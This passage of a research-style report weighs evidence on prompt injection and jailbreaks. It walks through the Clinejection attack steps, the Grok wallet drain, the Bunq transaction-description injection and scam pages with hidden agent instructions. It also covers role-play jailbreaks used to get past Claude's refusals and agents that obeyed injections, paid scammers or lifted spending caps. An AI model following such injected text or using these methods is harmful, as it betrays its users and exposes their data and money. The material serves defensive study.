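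The other campaign copied the website of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and added hidden text instructing agents to rank the copy first. Two models judged the copy genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when they could also see the real website. Mascellino reports no victims outside Zscaler's tests.

Criminals can also rent tools for making injections. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes what Proofpoint, an email security company, saw on closed criminal forums. Sellers offered programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. One PDF contained instructions for an agent to stop its task and send spreadsheets to the attacker. A calendar invitation contained instructions to upload information and then delete the evidence.

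A market like this shows that sellers expect customers, but not that the customers make money. Proofpoint said it was unclear how reliably agents would obey the instructions. It also said that attackers still relied heavily on deceiving people because that works.

### Why the same evidence supports both views

The disagreement comes partly from how each team rates injections. Unit 42 rates them by what the attacker wanted, because defenders seldom see which ones work, while Google also considered whether the attack was likely to succeed. Unit 42 gave its highest rating, "critical", to a hidden comment it found telling AI systems to delete their database. Google attributed similar commands mostly to website owners running experiments or playing pranks.

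Both methods are reasonable for some purposes. A company whose agent can delete a database should know that such comments exist, however crude. But a grade based on intent does not measure how much harm attackers are doing, and readers could easily mistake Unit 42's statement that attackers are "actively" weaponising injection for a finding about harm.

Unit 42, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Proofpoint all profit when customers worry about injection, and Google sells both AI agents and security services. This probably affects how they describe attacks more than the facts they report. Unit 42 admitted that it knew of no successful attack on an ad reviewer, and Zscaler published the 22 models that did not pay along with the 4 that did. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and they rarely say how many uninteresting ones they reviewed.

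The table gives the strongest claim each study can support, on the scale from a weakness to attempts, successes and serious harm.

| Source | Where the evidence comes from | What it would miss | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one web archive snapshot, plus server catalogues | Private messages and unfamiliar wording | People try, and some models obey in tests |
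| Google | Several snapshots of the same archive | Private messages and most social media | People try, and malicious attempts are growing |
| Unit 42 | The company's own telemetry | Whether any AI system obeyed | Criminals try |
| Mascellino, on Zscaler | Two scam campaigns | Any real victims | Criminals try, and some models pay in tests |
| Tarre, on Proofpoint | Criminal forums | What buyers do with the tools | Criminals are preparing |

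All the web studies support the claim that attackers try prompt injection, which is usually what people mean when they say attackers already exploit it. None of the studies contradicts the view that it is not yet serious, in the sense that it has done little damage. Khodayari and colleagues came close to stating both views, calling injection "not yet a dominant threat" but widespread enough to deserve attention. Evidence that attacks succeed has to come from particular incidents.

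### Attacks that researchers staged

Many of the best-known incidents are demonstrations by security researchers. In 2025, researchers found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) called it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their paper's title, although it was researchers who demonstrated it on a real product.

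A case from April 2026 shows how little such an attack can cost. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their company, Blue41, on the assistant of Bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker, who needs no access to the victim's phone, sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions in the description of the transfer. When the victim asks the assistant for recent transactions, it reads the description and can show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

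Coding agents can be attacked through code that looks clean. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a June demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project's files contained nothing obviously malicious, but its ordinary setup steps led the agent to fetch a hostile command from the domain name system (DNS) and run it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's computer.

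*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four more demonstrations from about ten days in July, at least one of which was not prompt injection. Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email. The mistake was in the ordinary code around the model, like those that Evtimov and colleagues found at Microsoft, so even a model that resisted every injection would have been exposed.

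In November 2026, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models as agents that handle money. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of the ten bypassed policies that users had set and lifted spending caps. By contrast, commercial models obeyed an injection from the web in only 5 of 800 trials. The first figure counts models and the second counts trials, but together they suggest that the injections now on the web are far weaker than those a skilled attacker could write, so a low success rate in the wild is poor evidence that agents are safe.

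### Attacks by outsiders

The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, is the clearest case of an outsider's prompt injection succeeding against a product in use. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, where they keep the code. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and could execute commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the report's title went straight into the agent's prompt.

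The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out what an attacker could do with this:

1. File a report whose title tells the agent to install a certain package before continuing. Installing the package runs the attacker's code.
2. Fill the project's shared storage with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub deletes the legitimate files there, and put altered files in their place.
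3. Wait for the nightly build of Cline to pick up the altered files and leak the passwords for publishing new versions.

Claude followed the instructions in the title every time Khan tested it on a copy of the project. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, received no answer to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within about half an hour of publication.

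By then somebody else had used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January that had an injection in its title and was filed by an account that was not Khan's. Cline tried to cancel the stolen passwords but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown person used the one that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. That version stayed up for eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

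Khan could not be certain that the attacker had got in through the agent, but Bargury's recovered report makes this very likely. The harm was slight because the attacker chose to add a program that was not malware. Bargury thought the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. Still, the attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware to the same people.

The case is also evidence on whether attackers learn from published research. Khan had tested the injection in a public copy of the project, and Bargury found that the attacker had copied it from there. Khan's tests were visible from 2 January, 26 days before the attack. The case involved one bug hunter rather than the large-scale use that Google was looking for, but it shows how quickly a working attack can spread once it is public.

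A theft of cryptocurrency on 4 May 2026 did more obvious harm. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, a separate program, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts, and had created a wallet for Grok's account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains how a public post came to authorize a transfer. The wallet held a membership token that expanded its transfer permissions. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Grok turned it into a command. Bankrbot treated the command as an order from the wallet's owner, so the attacker did not need to steal the wallet's private key.

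OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database (2026) also lists the case. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026), the attacker had given Grok's wallet the membership token, and returned 80% of the money after being identified and contacted. If so, the lasting loss was around $35,000. The agent was an unusual target because it held its own money, took messages from anybody, and was not acting for a customer. But the theft caused a real loss, and the attacker did not stage it as a test.

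In other cases the malware is real, but it is harder to judge what part prompt injection played. Levi (2026), in *clawhub supply chain attack*, found nine malicious "skills" (packages of instructions that agents can install) on a marketplace called ClawdHub. The skills had about 6,880 downloads in total, but a download does not show that an agent obeyed the instructions or that anyone lost anything.

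PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that spreads malware through fake software projects. Island, a company that sells a secure browser, found that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT could find these projects on their own and pass them on to the user. In some runs Claude noticed the malicious code and refused to recommend the project. Island says the method was designed to fool people. The attackers may therefore have reached additional victims through AI systems without writing anything aimed at those systems, and a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would not find their projects.

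Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, injected instructions into its own customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's agent was making ordinary queries through the company's official tool when it began to receive, instead of answers, instructions to provide the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer's checks indicated that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers.

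On 2 December 2026 the company confirmed this. It described the prompts as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them. No evidence has emerged that any agent handed over the data. The company's motive resembles that of the website owners in Khodayari's count, who also wanted to find out about or discourage automated visitors. But these visitors were paying customers using a tool the company had given them, and their agents had good reason to trust the tool's output.

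### What an attacker can gain from an agent

Google explains the shortage of serious attacks by their costs and benefits. Injection used to be difficult, and even an AI system that obeyed often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Suppose n agents read an attacker's text, a share q of them obey, each success is worth v to the attacker, and the whole attempt costs c. The attack pays if

> n × q × v > c

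Suppose the attacker in the $3 licence key scam rents a tool for $150 a month. If 4 agents in 26 pay, as in Zscaler's test, each visit earns about 46 cents on average, and the attacker needs about 325 visits a month to cover the rent. If only 5 in 800 pay, the rate at which commercial models obeyed injections in Khodayari's trials, the attacker needs 8,000 visits a month. Few fake documentation pages are likely to attract that many agents able to spend money. But a single theft on the scale of the Grok case, $175,000 before any refund, would cover the rent for 97 years.

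The value v has changed most. An agent is worth attacking when it has access to something valuable, reads text from strangers, and can act on what it reads. If any one of these is missing, the attacker gains much less. A stranger has no way to reach an agent that reads only its owner's instructions, even if it is powerful. The bank's assistant had private data and read strangers' text, but in the demonstration it could only display a message, so the attacker would still have needed to fool the customer. Cline's agent could run commands, and the storage it shared with the nightly build gave a route to the publishing passwords.

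Companies have been building more agents with all three properties because the same properties make an agent useful. For example, an assistant has to read incoming email to answer it. Human review used to stop some attacks, but Google Cloud points out that a coding agent may carry out the instructions in a project's files before the developer has read them.

Attacks have also become cheaper. Templates are free to copy, tools can be rented, and Google notes that attackers have begun to automate their work with agents. Adding an injection can cost almost nothing when the attacker is already running a scam. The fake documentation that Zscaler reported was also meant to cheat human developers, so its hidden text only had to work occasionally to be worth adding. This helps to explain why attempts are common and known losses are few. It also makes a rising number of attempts weak evidence that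 the attacks work, since people will keep trying something that is nearly free.

The share that obeys, q, is the part that better models reduce. But an attacker can raise it again by testing the attack first. Someone who hides text in a web page can rarely do this, but Cline's attacker could do it easily because the agent's prompt, model and tools were all public, as were the results of each attempt. The attacker filed several more test reports over the next few days. An open-source project that publishes its agent's settings gives every attacker this advantage, and so does any company whose agent answers strangers in public, as Grok does.

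People remain easy to fool, however. Proofpoint remarks that criminals keep using established methods, and Konstantin Berlin of Sophos makes a similar argument about malware. That argument could hold for some time for an ordinary office assistant. It is much weaker for agents like Cline's, where an attacker used a single sentence in a bug report instead of having to deceive a developer.

The arrival time of attackers, T, therefore depends on what an agent can reach and who can write to it. For agents that take text from anyone and can spend money or publish software, attackers had arrived by the first half of 2026, before defenders had a model that reliably resists injection. Owners of these agents can still reduce the value of an attack without waiting for such a model. Khan recommended that Cline limit its agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and that builds with access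 to publishing passwords stop using the shared storage. Cline could have made both changes on the day it switched the agent on, though neither makes the model better at recognising an injection.

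## Reports of misuse: jailbreaks and the growing stakes

People began trying to get past ChatGPT's refusals within days of its release in 2022, and they have done the same to every major chatbot since, so T in the lead-time rule is zero for jailbreaks. The harm was small for the first few years because a jailbreak gives an attacker only what the model can do, and early chatbots could do little that a search engine couldn't. Napalm recipes, for example, could already be found in libraries.

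That ceiling rises with each new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. A jailbreak that would have produced rude text in 2022 might now produce such an exploit.

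Let N be the number of attempts at misuse in a year, s the share that get past the safeguards, and u the extra harm an attacker can do with the model compared with doing without it. The harm that the model adds is then

> N × s × u

If a new model makes u ten times as large, its developer has to cut s to a tenth to keep the harm the same. The important date is therefore when u becomes large. Unlike the owner of a spam filter, the developer has some control over that date, because it decides when to release the model.

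### What developers have caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to MITRE, the operators got past Claude's refusals by breaking each attack into small tasks and giving Claude a role to play. In its summary, the law firm Paul Weiss says that Claude played an employee of a security firm testing a client's defences, and that it did 80 to 90% of the work independently. Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

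The spies used an ordinary lie, which was plausible because security firms do hire people to break into their clients' networks, and the requests look much the same whoever sends them. Like the phishers who blurred logos, the spies did not need gradient-based attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include:

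- A Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until they didn't.
- A group in Changsha, China, including two undergraduates, that ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.
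- Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. After breaking into one software company, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- One French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

The Russian case also bears on older classifiers. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos argued that criminals would find it hard to build a tool that keeps producing varied malware. By 2026, one group had automated most of that work, although a spy service differs from ordinary criminals.

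### What the reports leave out

Anthropic found these cases, and says that it chose the most notable ones and that they are not typical. A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the most common use of AI was for offensive tools such as malware, in 67.3% of the accounts. But the sample contains only people whom Anthropic's automated checks or investigators noticed. It may miss a careful attacker who asks for one harmless-looking piece at a time, and it excludes anyone who used a downloaded model on their own computer.

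Not every case involves a jailbreak, either. A model may answer a request to scan a website for flaws because honest people ask for the same thing. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from paying customers, which made the traffic look like theirs. This got around account bans, which work separately from the model's refusals. A better filter on harmful requests might not have stopped the parts of these operations that looked like normal programming, so the number of misuse cases is a poor estimate of how much harm jailbreaks do.

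The hardest quantity to measure is u, because nobody sees what the same attackers would have done without the model. Anthropic tries to judge it by how much the model added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, and says several of the campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible for the lone activist but harder to say for the Russian group, because Anthropic links its methods to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group that was breaking into government systems long before it could have used Claude.

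In the article *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security commentator Sanabria (2026) says that attackers clearly use AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites, but finds little sign that they commonly use it to discover new software flaws. Flaws that are years old still work well enough for them. If so, u is small for much ordinary crime even when the model is very capable, and grows quickly only when the model can do the whole job.

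Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos-class models in these eight months apart from one case of distillation (training another model on their answers). It credits the models' safeguards, and it may well be right. But the company had restricted access to Mythos, and the public version, Claude Fable 5, came out only in June. With few users over a short period, merely decent safeguards would have produced much the same result.

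### Thresholds in place of dates

Several developers now tie their safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, lists dangerous capabilities and the protections the company must have in place before it releases a model with them. One threshold in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

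Under this policy, the developer tests each model instead of predicting when a chatbot will become useful to a bioterrorist. Weaker safeguards are acceptable as long as the tests show that the model is below the threshold. This also avoids the waste that worries those who would rather wait, since users of a harmless model don't have to put up with strict filters.

The rule sets when a defence must be in use, though, and research has to start earlier by D + R, the time needed to find and install a defence. Suppose a filter takes 18 months to develop and the developer starts work when a model crosses the threshold. The developer must then either withhold the model for 18 months while competitors release theirs, or break its own rule. Thresholds therefore work best when researchers assume that a model will cross them and do the research beforehand.

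Tests of dangerous abilities are also uncertain. Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not established that it had. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI later slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Acting on doubt is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means that a developer's confidence in its own tests partly determines when it takes precautions.

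A company can withhold a model from release and still use it internally. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a model stronger than Mythos 5, while its staff used both models heavily. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from jailbreaking it unless they can steal access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed.

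### How Anthropic tested its filters

The most important part of the 2025 protections was a pair of classifiers that check what users ask and what Claude answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) had described the method about four months before the protections took effect. The developers first write a list of what is and isn't allowed, called a constitution. It might allow questions about making mustard and forbid questions about making mustard gas. A language model then writes thousands of example requests and answers on both sides of the line, and other programs translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second reads each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

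The team offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break an early version. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. The team required this because making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who has to invent a new trick for each step will probably give up or get caught. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

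That version refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so the team built a more practical one. They tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts.

| | Claude without the classifiers | Claude with the practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals in ordinary use | none | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | none | 23.7% |

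The extra refusals come to about one in every 260 conversations. The extra computing is more serious for a company that serves millions of people, because it raises the cost of every conversation by almost a quarter, and nearly all of those conversations are innocent.

The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of attacks, which is a weak test. Anthropic therefore put the practical version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. About 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people went into eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The practical version did break, but it took a crowd several days, whereas most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested let through over 90% of adaptive attacks.

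Part of the explanation may be that these classifiers cover only a small number of weapons and don't stop users who want malware or insults. Rando and colleagues argue that progress is hard partly because nobody can define a harmful answer. For those few weapons, though, experts can write a fairly good definition, and the developer can accept wrongly blocking some questions about chemistry homework.

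In January 2026 Anthropic published an improved design, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It judges each answer together with the question, because some attacks produce answers that look innocent on their own. A lightweight check screens all conversations and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The compute needed for a narrow filter fell a long way in about a year, much faster than anything in the history of robust image classifiers.

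### Hours to a jailbreak

AISI's researchers measure safeguards by how long it takes to get past them. This avoids one weakness of success rates, which depend heavily on the attacks someone tries. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart, roughly a 40-fold increase. The researchers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

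The improvement is uneven. Jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while other harmful requests took 10 minutes, because companies had put their effort into biological safeguards. A model can therefore be hard to misuse for a weapon and still produce abusive material that people post online the same day. Davies also found large differences between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

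Across the models AISI tested, scores on general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering effort. A developer that puts off this effort and waits for smarter models will probably find them about as easy to jailbreak.

How much protection 7 hours gives depends on what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. The researchers are experts, and a criminal might need weeks or might never succeed. But if someone finds a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the average effort is 25 seconds per person. The 7 hours give much more protection if the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it before it spreads, and bans accounts that keep trying. AISI's figure measures only the effort of finding a jailbreak, so a company with mediocre filters and fast monitoring might be safer than its score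 suggests.

### Holding back a release

A developer can delay a model if its filters aren't good enough. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In June the company released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5. Its classifiers were meant to block help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading detection (The Hacker News, 2026). Some users soon objected that Anthropic was quietly giving certain requests a weaker service, and the company changed course. Filters for hacking annoy more honest customers than filters for nerve gas do, because far more people have a legitimate reason to ask about software flaws.

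Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that a US government order had barred foreign nationals from using either model, apparently because officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's restrictions. The finding came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), government agencies had tested and approved Fable only days before its release. Later versions of Fable reached the public, but the episode shows that passing a test guarantees little when outsiders can start testing a fixed defence on launch day.

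In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer wait for the company's new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. Anthropic had paused their general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, 2026, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

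The release pause is separate from another delay described in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The release pause affects existing models and has no fixed end.

The classifiers were the safeguards for a less capable model, and a larger u requires a smaller s. Amodei did not say that they had got worse. The pause is probably the clearest case so far of a company losing money because its defences were late. Anthropic loses sales every month, which gives it a commercial reason to have started sooner. The lost sales also give it a reason to decide that its classifiers are good enough, and Anthropic makes that decision itself. Amodei wants the law to play a part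 in that decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

### When anyone can download the model

Filters and monitoring work only if attackers have to use the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, retrain it to stop refusing, and run it without any filter or monitoring. The developer cannot take the model back. Even a robust filter therefore protects only until an open model can do what the filtered model does, because criminals can then use the open model instead.

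That may not take long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared overall scores on a set of standard tests. The best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap seems to be wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put it at 6 to 7 months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

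In June 2026, Fable 5 gave the public a version of Mythos 5 restricted by filters. From 4 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models perform about equally well in three of AISI's simulated networks. At least by this measure, Fable's filters kept the ability to attack such networks from the public for about five months.

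Let g be the gap in months, h the harm that attackers would do each month with an unfiltered model, and b the share of it that the filter prevents. If the developer releases the model and adds the filter w months later, the filter prevents

> b × (g − w) × h

If the gap is 5 months and a filter stops 90% of the harm, having the filter ready on launch day prevents 4.5 months' worth of harm. Having it ready two months late prevents 2.7 months' worth, which is 40% less. If the gap were two years, the same delay would lose only about 8% of the benefit. The objection therefore implies that filters are worth less, but also that a delay loses a larger share of their benefit. A developer that starts looking for a filter only after release may finish after the gap has closed, when the filter can no longer prevent any harm.

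Defenders of filters reply that the months are valuable because they give others time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted security teams first, and that these teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. On this view, the filter only has to hold until people have installed the fixes. AISI likewise describes the gap as preparation time.

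Five months may be too short for that. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Finding flaws early helps less if attackers can build an attack from a published fix before most people receive it.

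Another reply is that attackers evidently still want the closed models. The criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report stole customers' keys and ran a market in them, even though capable open models were free. Some were probably after the free computing power, but the group that spent so much effort on an unreleased Claude model clearly thought the newest one was worth having. Even when an open model catches up with Fable 5, the filters on newer models still cover whatever those models can do beyond it. Raschka also counts the 93-day gap from public release, so a company that holds a model back may have had the same ability for longer.

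Open models are easy to jailbreak, but there is little evidence so far that they have caused harm. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, so this comparison calls for some caution. But AISI also met little resistance when it tested other open models, and Davies found open models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer has no logs to search when a criminal runs the model on their own computer.

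Lambert reconsidered a few weeks later, after a run of critical software flaws became public in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats that month as when the risks of AI in cybersecurity began to materialise, but also thinks the hurried repairs looked like the system working. Defenders use open models too, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the same article responds that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its methods in a week.

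The replies that rely on a head start work much better for software than for biology. A company can fix a program within months, but developing a new vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes longer than any of these gaps. AISI also warns that its hacking results don't measure other abilities, so the gap for biological weapons could be shorter or longer. If it is about as short, filters on closed models will delay a determined bioterrorist by a few months, and most of the remaining protection must come from what open-model developers do before they publish the weights.

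## Surveys and forecasts: what practitioners said and what was predicted

AI developers such as Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they catch, but most companies that use machine learning publish nothing about attacks on their systems. Since 2020 researchers have tried to learn about these attacks by asking the people who build and protect those systems. The answers are good evidence of how much companies knew and cared about attacks, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks happened.

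### Important, but not a job for anyone

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Most of the organisations were large and in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently counting three government bodies that gave no clear answer.) All 28 called the security of their AI systems important, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, busy with malware and targeted phishing, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

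When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and only 2 chose adversarial examples. The team thought poisoning might have stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. If so, one famous incident influenced the ranking more than any estimate of risk did. Many security analysts also wrongly assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow already protected models against attack.

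Individual practitioners had much the same attitude. For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 of them online between July and October 2020. The questionnaire described four attacks, including evasion and poisoning, and 24% of the practitioners had heard of none of them. Yet 65% said that securing their models was important or very important, and these people knew no more about the subject than the others. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, only 94 finished it (the 83 plus some students). Those who finished were probably more interested in security than most, so awareness among practitioners in general may have been lower.

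Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might get in. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. Four thought that protecting the model was someone else's job, such as the client's or another team's. One, whose product let users upload pictures, was not worried because the company had seen few attempts to get around its rules.

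Someone at a cybersecurity company disagreed. They had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud, but thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. That agrees with the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found simple tricks and no sign that attackers used gradients. Companies asked whether they have encountered adversarial machine learning may therefore answer "no" even if people fool their models every week.

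### Counting attacks with a questionnaire

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues avoided some of this problem by asking 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system, and then asking for a description. Twenty-four (17%) said yes. Of these, nine gave descriptions too vague to classify, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and five described attacks on machine learning.

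Two of the five were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. The other three were job seekers spamming a system to work out what it rewarded, workers sabotaging the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation, and an unexplained case of systems being retrained to give false outputs. So about 2% of the sample had probably seen a deliberate attack on a model.

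That figure depends on what people noticed. If a is the share of practitioners whose systems someone has attacked, and d is the share of those practitioners who noticed, the survey measures

> a × d

A result of 2% could mean that attackers targeted 2% of the practitioners and all of them noticed, or that attackers targeted 20% and one in ten of them noticed. The second is plausible because Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers had no means of detecting such attacks.

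Surveys can measure practitioners' concern, but the results are hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Practitioners rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still rated it a serious concern. People who already knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the real attacks, but people who had experienced a circumvention were not more worried. If later surveys find more concern, it may be because more practitioners have learned about the subject.

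Practitioners who had seen a circumvention worked at organisations with more protective measures, such as incident response plans. These organisations may have acted only after something went wrong, or well-protected organisations may notice more attacks.

For planning, these surveys are more informative about R, the time needed to put a defence into use, than about T, the time until attackers arrive. In 2020, many companies would have had no one to install a working defence. Researchers who assume that companies will adopt a defence within months of publication are probably too optimistic.

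### What outsiders can reach

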